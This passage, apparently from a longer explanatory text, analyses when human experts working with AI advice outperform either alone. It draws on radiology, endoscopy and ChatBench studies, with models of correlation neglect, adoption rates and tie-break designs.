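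A hospital that knows its AI is ten points overconfident can subtract ten points from the AI's stated confidence before displaying it, which is simpler than warning the doctors.

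## Allow for evidence that the person and the AI share

So far the doctor has either accepted the AI's recommendation or ignored it and solved the case herself. She can also treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence. If her examination suggests a 40% chance of readmission and the AI displays 80%, she may settle on a figure between the two. How far she should move toward the AI's figure depends on how much of its evidence she has already seen. The AI adds less to what she knows if it used blood tests she has already read than if it used a file she never opened.

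### Why more information cannot hurt an ideal user

An ideal Bayesian user knows how her own evidence, the AI's output and the truth vary together, and she combines her evidence with the output by the rules of probability. The AI's advice can mislead her about a single patient, but it cannot raise her average loss, because she can always ignore it and she chooses the best option.

Amin and colleagues express this as the value of information. Let v(H) be the most that the doctor's own evidence can reduce her average loss, compared with the best she could do knowing nothing about the patient. Let v(H, A) be the most that her evidence and the AI's output can reduce it together. The marginal value of the AI's information is

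v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H),

which is never negative.

A doctor with a perfect mental model knows how often a 75% recommendation is right. The ideal user knows much more, because she also knows how often it is right when her own examination points the other way. With this kind of knowledge, a doctor would decide correctly for all 100 patients in Peng and colleagues' example.

An AI's marginal value can be very different from its value on its own. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If their errors are unrelated, a flag from either one, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. Flags from both mean an 83.1% chance. This AI is almost worthless alone but very useful to the doctor. Conversely, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be accurate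 alone but of little use to her. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards.

Real users fall short of the ideal, so the result of giving them advice has two parts:

benefit of advice = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for misuse.

The advice does harm when the penalty is the larger of the two. This is true by definition if the penalty just means the gap between a real user and an ideal one. Amin and colleagues' theorem shows how to calculate the penalty for squared error and log-loss, by scoring the user's estimates against the ideal user's instead of against the truth. With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the two sets of estimates, so a few large departures from the ideal can add more to it than many small ones. The theorem does not cover the share of right decisions.

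### Counting the same evidence twice

To predict the penalty, a model has to specify how people misuse advice. Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence even though the two share sources.

Suppose the doctor estimates a patient's frailty on a numerical scale, and her loss is the squared error. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Before the examination she knows only that frailty has a variance of 1 across patients, so her prior precision τ₀ is 1. She then makes ten findings with a precision of 0.1 each, so her own evidence has a precision τₕ of 1. The AI averages three findings of the same quality, so its precision τₐ is 0.3. Two of those three are among her ten.

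The overlap r is the share of the AI's information that the person already has, which here is two thirds. (The calculations below use r = 0.67, as one of Amin and colleagues' charts does.)

A doctor who neglects the correlation weights each source by its precision. She puts 43% of the weight on the average patient, 43% on her own findings and 13% on the AI's estimate. The ideal user would put 49%, 45% and 6%. With T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ, the neglectful doctor's average loss is

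1/T + 2rτₐ/T².

The first term is the loss she would have if the AI's evidence were all new, and the second is the loss the overlap adds. In the example they are 0.435 and 0.076, for a total of 0.511. Her unaided loss is 1/(τ₀ + τₕ) = 0.500, so the advice has increased her loss. It has also made her more confident, because she believes her loss is only 0.435.

For an ideal user, the advice is worth having. Its new part has a precision of

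(1 − r)²/(1/τₐ − r²/τₕ),

or about 0.038. Adding this to the 2 she already has reduces her loss to 0.491. The marginal value of the AI's information is therefore 0.009, the penalty for misuse is 0.020, and the benefit of advice is −0.011.

Even the ideal user gets little from the AI here, because it displays only a single average of two old findings and one new one. If it displayed the new finding separately, her loss would fall to 1/2.1 = 0.476. The neglectful doctor would do just as well, since the new finding is independent of her own, as she assumes. Amin and colleagues suggest displays that separate new information from old as a way to reduce correlation neglect. In this example, such a display would help more than teaching the doctor to discount the average correctly.

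### When advice helps and when automation does better

Amin and colleagues derive two thresholds for a user who neglects the correlation. Advice helps her if the AI's precision is above

(τ₀ + τₕ)(2r − 1),

which is 0.68 in the example. The AI alone does better than she does with its advice if

2rτₐ(τ₀ + τₐ) > τₕ(τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ),

which happens once τₐ passes about 1.10. Complementarity therefore holds only between 0.68 and 1.10. The table gives the average loss at one point in each range.

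| AI's precision | Doctor alone | AI alone | Ideal user with advice | Neglectful doctor with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.491 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.488 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.463 |

If the overlap is below one half, the first threshold is negative, so even a weak AI helps. As the overlap grows, the two thresholds move closer together, and with these precisions they meet at r = 0.75. Above that level, a neglectful user gets no complementarity, however good the AI is.

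Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The second condition is essential because an ideal user never does worse than the AI alone. The person and the AI must also share some evidence. If they share none (r = 0), the neglectful doctor is right to treat the evidence as independent, and she never does worse than the AI alone.

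The conclusion also depends on how far the AI can improve. In the model, an AI improves by drawing more findings at random from a fixed pool, which keeps r roughly constant. But it cannot share more findings with the doctor than she has, so its precision cannot exceed τₕ/r, or 1.49 in the example, and it reaches that limit only if it has all of her findings. A doctor also notices things that never reach the AI's data, such as how a patient walks into the room. If the AI can get only a fraction f of her evidence, the limit falls to f × 1.49, which is above the automation threshold only if f is more than about 74%. If it can get only half, its precision stops at about 0.75, where the doctor with advice still does best. New sensors or records could change this limit by enlarging the pool, but they would also change the overlap.

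### Radiologists with and without an AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of these ideas. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, displayed a probability for each condition on a list. The results for 140 radiologists in the section on human error come from the same project.

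All the radiologists saw the X-ray. The experiment independently varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.

Most participants read each patient once, with a different set of patients for each of the four combinations. Another 33 read every patient under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart, so that the researchers could learn how the same person's view of the same patient changes with advice. A further 35 read each patient first without the AI and then with it.

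Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital as the right answer. These radiologists saw the X-ray and the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the structures around it.

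By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to an X-ray with the condition than to one without, was 0.85. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate raised the AUC to 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

The radiologists did not get this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. But their average error, the distance between their probability and the panel's verdict, was 22.6 points without the AI or the clinical history. The AI changed this error by +0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, while the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points. The radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient with the AI.

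The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the predicted probability of a condition was below 20%, and did harm when it was in the uncertain middle range. They helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there.

The harm in the middle range is probably real. This error measure rewards extreme answers, as the meteorologist's payment scheme did, so an AI that made people's answers less extreme could look harmful when it wasn't. But wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up also became more common when the AI was unsure, and counting wrong decisions doesn't reward extreme answers.

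### How the radiologists weighed the AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' use of the AI with an equation in log-odds:

log-odds with the AI = b × (the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds without the AI).

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely its prediction would be if the condition were present, divided by how likely it would be if the condition were absent. An ideal user has b = d = 1 and works out this ratio given everything she has already seen in the X-ray. A user who neglects the dependence works it out as if she had seen nothing. If b is smaller than d, she underweights the AI relative to her own evidence, and if b is larger, she overweights it. (The paper calls these automation neglect and automation bias.)

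The researchers could not observe what a radiologist had noticed in an image, so they used her unaided estimates as a stand-in and trained a model to predict the panel's verdict from those estimates and the AI's predictions. They then compared three versions of the equation. The version in which radiologists ignore the dependence fitted much better than the two in which they allow for it, with a misfit statistic of 3.25 compared with 32.22 and 29.27.

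In the best version, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20% and then sees a prediction that, taken alone, would quadruple the odds. If the prediction were independent of what she had seen, she should move to 50%, but with these fitted weights she moves to about 30%.

The radiologists therefore made two mistakes at once, with different consequences. Underweighting the AI's prediction wastes information but does no harm by itself. Suppose a radiologist orders follow-up whenever the probability is above 50%. Her own estimate is 60%, and the AI's prediction, properly used, would lower it to 30%. If she moves only part of the way, she either stays above 50% and decides as she would have alone, or drops below it and decides as the ideal user would. Overweighting is riskier. If the ideal estimate were 52% and she moved twice as far as she should, she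 would end at 44% and wrongly decide against follow-up.

This guarantee requires d to be exactly 1. With d at 0.88, she also gives her own evidence less weight when she sees the AI, which can change a decision even if the AI adds nothing. Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off for follow-up is 33%. An unaided estimate of 32% would become 34%, which is above the cut-off. But this affects only estimates within about two points of the cut-off, so it can't explain much of the harm.

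### Why ignoring shared evidence can do harm

Ignoring the dependence can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends Amin and colleagues' model to yes-or-no decisions, so it can be applied to the earlier example of the doctor who is right for 90% of patients and the AI that is right for 81%. In this version of the example, the chance of readmission is 50% before considering either source's evidence, and the log-odds from each source follow bell curves.

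Suppose a doctor's own evidence puts the chance of readmission at 90% and the AI displays 55%. If their evidence were independent, the AI's estimate would mildly support hers, and she should move up to 92%. With an overlap of 0.67, she should move down to 88%. She has already seen most of the AI's evidence and found it convincing, so the AI should have displayed more than 55%. Because it didn't, the evidence she hasn't seen probably points the other way. If she ignores the overlap and gives the AI a weight of only 0.26, she ends at 90.5%. Underweighting the AI makes her error smaller, but she still moves in the wrong direction.

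Something similar seems to have happened to the radiologists. When the AI displayed a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although an ideal user would have lowered them. Only about 15% of the panel's verdicts were positive, so a radiologist who treats a prediction of 30% as independent evidence would see a reason to raise their estimate. One who allows for the fact that they and the AI examined the same image may have reason to lower it.

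Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen to a radiologist who ignored the dependence but gave the AI full weight. Negative numbers in the table are reductions in error.

| Where ignoring the dependence would take her | Share of readings | Observed effect of the AI, in points | Effect for an ideal user, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, but no further than she should go | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
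| The right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The observed effects almost cancel when weighted by their shares, while the ideal user's error falls by nearly 8 points, about a third of the total. Some of that drop probably comes from correcting the radiologists' own estimates, since the model used to calculate it was also trained on those estimates.

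The pattern strongly supports some form of dependence neglect, because underweighting alone cannot make any of these groups worse. The cause is less clear, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from wrong beliefs about the AI.

The evidence for underweighting is weaker. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's unaided estimates for over- or underconfidence, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence almost as much weight as their own. The version that ignored the dependence still fit best of the three.

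### Who should read which X-ray

If radiologists were ideal users, a hospital would automate the cases where a radiologist's time costs more than her judgement is worth, and show her the AI's prediction in all the others.

The best policy is different when it is based on the radiologists' actual behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They priced a reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed condition. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy lets the AI decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. If a miss costs enough, the policy involves radiologists in 51% of cases, and in most of those they don't see the AI's prediction.

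The policy with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having them read everything unaided. It works because the AI tends to do best when it is confident, and the radiologists do better when it isn't. Showing them the AI's prediction helps mainly when the AI is confident that a condition is absent, and in those cases the AI alone does even better. A hospital that trained its radiologists to use the predictions well would have reason to show them the predictions far more often.

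### How much depends on the expert panel

The panel's verdict is an opinion, and five specialists can make the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues defend using it, arguing that patients would probably benefit from diagnoses closer to an expert consensus, and that records of later outcomes are incomplete because only some patients get further tests. They also repeated the analysis with other standards. The effects in the table are changes in error, with standard errors of about 0.4 points.

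| What counts as the right answer | Radiologists the AI beats | Effect of the AI, in points | Effect of the history, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's average is above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| The panel's average is above 30% | 78% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| The panel's verdict, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Other participants' average, with the history | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
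| Other participants' average, without the history | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

The AI has no large average benefit under any standard, so this finding seems reliable. The AI's best result, a reduction of 0.6 points, comes from comparing the radiologists with the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict.

The AI's superiority is less certain. The finding that it beats 78% of radiologists, which might lead a hospital to automate half its cases, depends heavily on the opinions of five people. Judged by the other participants' readings, the AI is slightly worse than the typical radiologist, though those readings may favour the radiologists, who are likely to share habits with one another.

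The benefit of clinical history also depends on the standard. The panel read the history, so other readers who see it may agree with the panel more often, whether or not it brings them closer to the truth. The benefit disappears when the standard comes from people who had not seen the history. The history may still be useful, because agreement with that standard doesn't measure what the history adds.

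### When two mistakes offset each other

Kong and colleagues' model also predicts what happens when someone both underweights advice and ignores the overlap. The table gives the doctor's accuracy with the 81% AI from the running example and with a weaker AI. Working alone, this doctor is right for 90% of patients.

| How she uses the advice | 81% AI, r = 0 | 81% AI, r = 0.67 | 70% AI, r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
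| As an ideal user | 94.0% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Ignores any overlap, full weight | 94.0% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Ignores any overlap, weight of 0.26 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.2% |

Without overlap, underweighting the AI lowers her accuracy by almost two percentage points. With an overlap of 0.67, underweighting makes her more accurate than full weight would. At that overlap, the weaker AI slightly lowers her accuracy if she gives it full weight, but slightly raises it if she underweights it. Teaching this doctor to trust the AI fully, without also teaching her about the overlap, would make her less accurate.

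In this model, the advice can do harm only if r is greater than 1 − b/2. The limit is 0.5 at full weight, as in Amin and colleagues' model, and 0.87 at a weight of 0.26. But a doctor who gives the advice a low weight also makes less use of a strong AI's evidence, so automation overtakes the doctor sooner.

Overlap matters more than misuse in the table. Even an ideal user loses more than three points when the overlap rises from 0 to 0.67. A hospital choosing between two equally accurate AIs should therefore prefer the one that uses evidence its doctors don't have.

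Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap and the weights from ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two chatbots, both since superseded. People's accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with a chatbot. People using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o achieved alone. People using the smaller Llama-3.1-8b reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for the model alone, a difference too small to show which was more accurate.

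The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so people had little shared evidence to count twice, which fits the large benefit. By subject, the overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. GPT-4o, the stronger chatbot, shared less evidence with its users than Llama did, which suggests that overlap isn't a fixed property of a subject. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the overlap people allowed for.

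The estimated weight on the AI was 0.285, close to the radiologists' 0.26. Kong and colleagues interpret this low weight as a lack of trust, but it may partly reflect a lack of information. They measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts, while the participants saw only one conversation. If someone can't tell that the AI is right 98% of the time on one question and 60% on another, she will seem to underweight it on the first, however much she trusts it in general.

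Their simulation of better-calibrated trust gives this reading some support. When a person and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose between their answers using the person's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on that question. This raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4. The participants had been able to read Llama's reasoning and reject some of its bad answers, which the rule could not do.

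## Count how disagreements between person and AI are settled

The models so far use a person's beliefs to predict when she will follow the AI. A forecaster can instead count what people do when the AI contradicts them. If a person keeps every answer that she and the AI share, advice can change her accuracy only where they disagree. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The effect of the advice therefore depends on how often she switches to the AI's answer when it is right and how often she switches when it is wrong.

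### Two adoption rates

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put this into a formula. Let a be the person's unaided accuracy and θ the AI's accuracy. R is the share of right opposing advice that she adopts, and W is the share of wrong opposing advice that she adopts. If her errors are independent of the AI's, her accuracy with advice is

aθ + a(1 − θ)(1 − W) + (1 − a)θR.

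The first term counts the cases that the person and the AI both get right, the second those where she is right to keep her answer, and the third those where she is right to switch to the AI's. Across the paper's ten datasets, when the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its advice on average 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The table applies these rates to 100 cases, with a person who is right on 70% and an AI that is right on 80%.

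| Who is right at first | Cases | Right in the end, with perfect sorting | Right in the end, at the observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the person | 14 | 14 | 11.2 |
| Only the AI | 24 | 24 | 8.2 |
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 94 | 75.4 |

A person who could always tell right advice from wrong would reach 94% accuracy. At the observed rates she reaches about 75%, which is better than working alone but worse than automation.

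Subtracting a from the formula gives

benefit of advice = (1 − a)θR − a(1 − θ)W.

The advice helps if R/W is greater than a(1 − θ)/((1 − a)θ). Here the limit is 14/24, or 0.58, so she would gain even if she adopted right and wrong advice equally often. For the doctor in the running example, who is right for 90% of patients and whose AI is right for 81%, the limit is 2.1 if their errors are independent. The observed ratio is 1.7, so the same adoption rates would lower her accuracy to 89.3%. A doctor that accurate may well be more selective than the average participant, so a forecaster should check whether another group's adoption rates apply before using them.

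### Why a perfect mental model does not reach 94%

To reach 94% accuracy, the person would have to know who is right in each of the 38 disagreements, but a perfect mental model gives her only probabilities. If the AI displays 80% confidence on every case, she does best to side with it every time, which makes her accuracy 80%.

She can do a little better if the AI's confidence varies. Suppose it displays 95% for half of the cases and 65% for the rest, which still averages 80%. She should then adopt all the opposing advice in the first half and none in the second. She would adopt 59% of the right opposing advice and 12.5% of the wrong, and her accuracy would be 82.5%. The 75.4% in the table is 18.6 points below 94%. She could not gain 11.5 of those points with this AI, and would lose only the other 7.1 by using its advice badly.

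### Reluctance and poor discrimination

People may reject right advice because they dislike changing their minds, or because they can't tell it from wrong advice. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, treating right advice as the signal that a person has to detect. They define

d′ = z(R) − z(W) and c = −½[z(R) + z(W)],

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the person discriminates between right and wrong advice, and is zero if she adopts both equally often. The second, c, is her response bias. It is positive if she tends to reject opposing advice and negative if she tends to accept it.

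The average adoption rates correspond to a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people discriminated poorly and were reluctant to switch. The next table shows what the person with 70% accuracy would gain from improving either.

| Discrimination (d′) | Accuracy with the observed bias | Accuracy with the best possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (observed) | 75.4% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 88.3% |

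With the observed ability to discriminate between right and wrong advice, a person with the best bias would adopt 93% of the right advice that opposes her own judgment and 85% of the wrong. This is close to letting the AI decide every case, and barely more accurate. To do much better than the AI, she has to discriminate better.

Which fault lowers accuracy more depends on the task. In one of the datasets, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. They could have been much more accurate just by accepting more of its advice. In another, which used book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's bias was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped.

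People can tell good AI advice from bad when the AI gives usable signs of its reliability. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) asked 21 endoscopists to diagnose growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, then to diagnose them again at least two weeks later with an AI's opinion on screen. The AI displayed no confidence figure, but its label could change or disappear during a video, and the endoscopists seem to have read this as hesitation. When they rated the AI's confidence as very low, the AI was right 67% of the time and they switched to its opinion in 28% of disagreements. When they rated its confidence as very high, it was right 91% of the time and they switched in 89%. Their own confidence mattered less, with switching rates ranging from 60% to 74%.

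### Asking a second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues propose a way to avoid the problem of judging advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In the example, a second person who is also right on 70% of cases, independently of the others, would raise accuracy to 82.6%.

The comparison used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The researchers simulated the tie-break by taking people's unaided answers, forming every possible pair of people for each case, and working out what each pair and the AI would have decided. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received advice.

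| Task | AI's accuracy | Gain of tie-break over advice, in points | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer (24 images) | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer (196 images) | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
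| Sentiment of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

The tie-break did better in all ten datasets, and by 4.45 points overall. That figure weights each case equally, and more than half of the cases are rearrest predictions by laypeople. Weighting each dataset equally gives an average gain of 3.4 points. In four datasets (headlines, beer reviews, the smaller skin cancer set and the non-expert endoscopists), the 95% interval for the gain includes zero.

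In 16 further comparisons, the advice came with explanations. The tie-break was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. Those three were all on the hotel reviews, where the second person's accuracy is close to chance.

The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right (R) and 53% of those where it was wrong (W). This gives a d′ of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of people who received advice. Berger and colleagues attribute the result partly to advice-takers' poor discrimination. But these averages suggest that the second person discriminated no better than advice-takers did, and that most of the gain came from having no earlier answer to defend.

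Across the datasets, the AI disagreed with the first person in 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in 21 of them and wrong in 13. Always siding with the AI would therefore settle 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly. A second person who breaks the tie, at the observed rates, also settles about 21 correctly, while people with AI advice settle between 17 and 18. On average, then, the second person improves accuracy compared with advice but adds almost no accuracy compared with automation. The hospital's extra staffing does ensure that at least one person has independently reached each final decision.

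In the example with 70% and 80% accuracy, the observed tie-break rates give a final accuracy of 79.6%. The hospital would need 38 second opinions per 100 cases to make about four more right decisions than with advice, or roughly nine for each extra right decision. The gain depends on who gives the second opinion. People in the middle third for unaided accuracy did 9.7 points better than with advice when someone from the top third broke the tie, and 3.3 points worse when someone from the bottom third did. A senior doctor's time may therefore be best spent on cases where a junior colleague and the AI disagree.

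The tie-break also works less well if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the tie-break with the AI alone and with a majority vote of three people. If all errors are independent, the tie-break beats both whenever the AI is more accurate than one person but less reliable than two people who agree. For people who are right 70% of the time, the AI's accuracy must be between 70% and 84.5%. If people's answers correlate strongly with one another and with the AI's, the tie-break can't beat both at any level of AI accuracy. The observed rates show some of this correlation. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, but these rates would be equal if the second person's errors were independent of the AI's.

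In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues report separate medical studies in which a tie-break of this kind was the most accurate arrangement for knee scans (87%), spinal X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). For ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), showing readers the AI's advice from the start was most accurate, at 82%.

### How well the formula predicted the results

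In 37 of 41 comparisons, Berger and colleagues' model correctly predicted whether the tie-break or advice would be more accurate. Two of its four mistakes involved differences too small to matter.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers estimated the adoption rates from the same data. Once those rates are known, the formula for advice does little more than add up what people did. The comparison then mainly tests the assumptions that errors are independent and that people never change an answer they share with the AI. Always predicting that the tie-break would win would also have been right for all ten datasets and most of the other comparisons. A harder test would use the adoption rates from one hospital to predict the results at another.

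The rates are uncertain for four of the datasets, in which different people worked with and without advice. Because no one in those studies answered both before and after seeing advice, the researchers inferred adoption from the difference between the two groups. They recorded an adoption rate of zero where the unaided group already agreed unanimously with the AI, which lowers the average, and where people with advice had moved away from the AI, which raises it.

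### Counting overrides and adoptions

Campagner and colleagues make no assumption about independence, and derive conditions for complementarity from four counts.

| | The AI is wrong and the person is right | The AI is right and the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her answer | Right override | Wrong override |
| She switches to the AI's answer | Wrong adoption | Right adoption |

Suppose there are two possible answers and she always keeps an answer that she and the AI share. Her final decision then differs from the AI's answer only when she overrides it. Each right override adds one right decision to what automation would have achieved, and each wrong override removes one. So

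right decisions with advice − the AI's right decisions = right overrides − wrong overrides.

Her final decision differs from her own first answer only when she adopts the AI's, so by the same reasoning

right decisions with advice − her unaided right decisions = right adoptions − wrong adoptions.

Complementarity therefore holds exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones and right adoptions outnumber wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues call the first condition human correction and the second algorithmic correction. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person alone. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out complementarity here, because a doctor can use anything she notices about a case, not just the two confidence figures.

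In the example where the person is 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, she correctly overrides the AI in 11.2 of every 100 cases and wrongly in 15.8, so she ends up 4.6 points below the AI. She correctly switches to the AI's answer in 8.2 cases and wrongly in 2.8, which puts her 5.4 points above her unaided accuracy.

Real people sometimes change an answer that they and the AI share. In a study of knee MRI scans, radiologists correctly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly overrode it 238 times, which alone would leave them with 36 fewer right decisions than the AI. They actually made 46 fewer, 1,196 compared with 1,242. The other ten come from shared answers, because the radiologists abandoned 11 that were right and one that was wrong. Campagner and colleagues' most general condition allows for this by adding the net effect of such changes, here −10, to both equations.

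These conditions differ from the usual idea of appropriate reliance, which Campagner and colleagues define as adopting right advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than adopting it. Suppose an AI is right in 40 of its 50 disagreements with a doctor, and she adopts 25 of the 40 right answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones. She meets both parts of the definition, but automation would do better because she overrides the AI wrongly 15 times and rightly only 8 times.

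### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, received the AI's opinion and then made a final decision. The last two columns give the figure for "right" first and the figure for "wrong" second. The adoption rates are calculated from the counts.

| Study | AI | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with advice | Overrides, right and wrong | Opposing advice adopted, right and wrong |
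|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202, 238 | 16%, 9% |
| ECG | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71, 102 | 41%, 14% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410, 649 | 37%, 15% |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336, 350 | 34%, 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494, 345 | 34%, 22% |
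| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45, 9 | 81%, 10% |
| Colorectal growths, endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954, 251 | 77%, 36% |

Advice improved accuracy in all seven studies, but only the last three showed complementarity. In the other four, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones. The failure on small-bowel lesions is inconclusive, because 14 more wrong overrides than right ones, out of 686, could easily be chance.

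The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. In the failures, clinicians overrode the AI too often. The knee radiologists rejected 84% of the AI's correct advice when it contradicted them, and clinicians adopted less than half of such advice in each of the four failures. These counts don't support the explanation given by Campagner and colleagues, a "dominance trap" in which people rely so much on a strong AI that they stop correcting it.

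A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly override. The clinicians in the bleeding study used advice better than those in the colitis study, adopting more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. They still fell short of complementarity because their AI was stronger relative to their own skill. Judging the two groups by whether they achieved complementarity would therefore wrongly rank the colitis clinicians as the better users of advice.

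All four failures, and the success on ulcerative colitis, involved simulated AIs. Researchers chose how often those AIs were right, so the studies provide little evidence of how often real AIs outperform clinicians. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, who ran the knee and ECG studies, set the ECG system's accuracy at 70% because similar readers had averaged slightly less in an earlier study. They also made its first five answers correct so that readers wouldn't start out distrusting it. A simulated AI may also err on different cases from a real one, which changes how many of its errors a clinician can catch.

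The successes have problems of their own:

- In the colitis study, clinicians made 70 more right decisions with advice than without it, but 37 of these are the net gain from changing answers that they and the AI shared. The AI's opinion gave them no reason to change those answers, so a second look at the case may have done as much as the advice.
- The X-ray study had the largest gain, but its reported size (seven orthopaedists and 12 images) would give 84 decisions, and the counts add up to 288.
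- In the colorectal study, which uses Reverberi and colleagues' data, the AI's 73% counts every opinion that the endoscopists found unclear or missed as an error. When an algorithm interprets the AI's output instead, its accuracy is 79.3%, and the endoscopists' 80.2% with advice is barely higher. Leaving out the unclear cases raises the AI to about 85%, but that figure isn't comparable with the endoscopists' accuracy on all the videos.

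It may also matter whether clinicians answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. In the table's results, they always committed to an answer first. Cabitza and colleagues also tested the opposite order in the knee and ECG studies, where clinicians who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate than those who answered first, and more accurate than the AI alone. Two of the four failures might therefore have been successes if the clinicians had seen the AI's answer first.

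### What a hospital can work out beforehand

A hospital cannot use the conditions to predict complementarity before a trial, because counting overrides and adoptions requires the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer, the doctor's final decision and the correct answer for each case. With those data, the hospital can directly compare the accuracy of the doctors alone, the AI alone and the doctors with the AI. The counts then help explain the result, for example by showing whether the doctors overrode the AI too often or too rarely.

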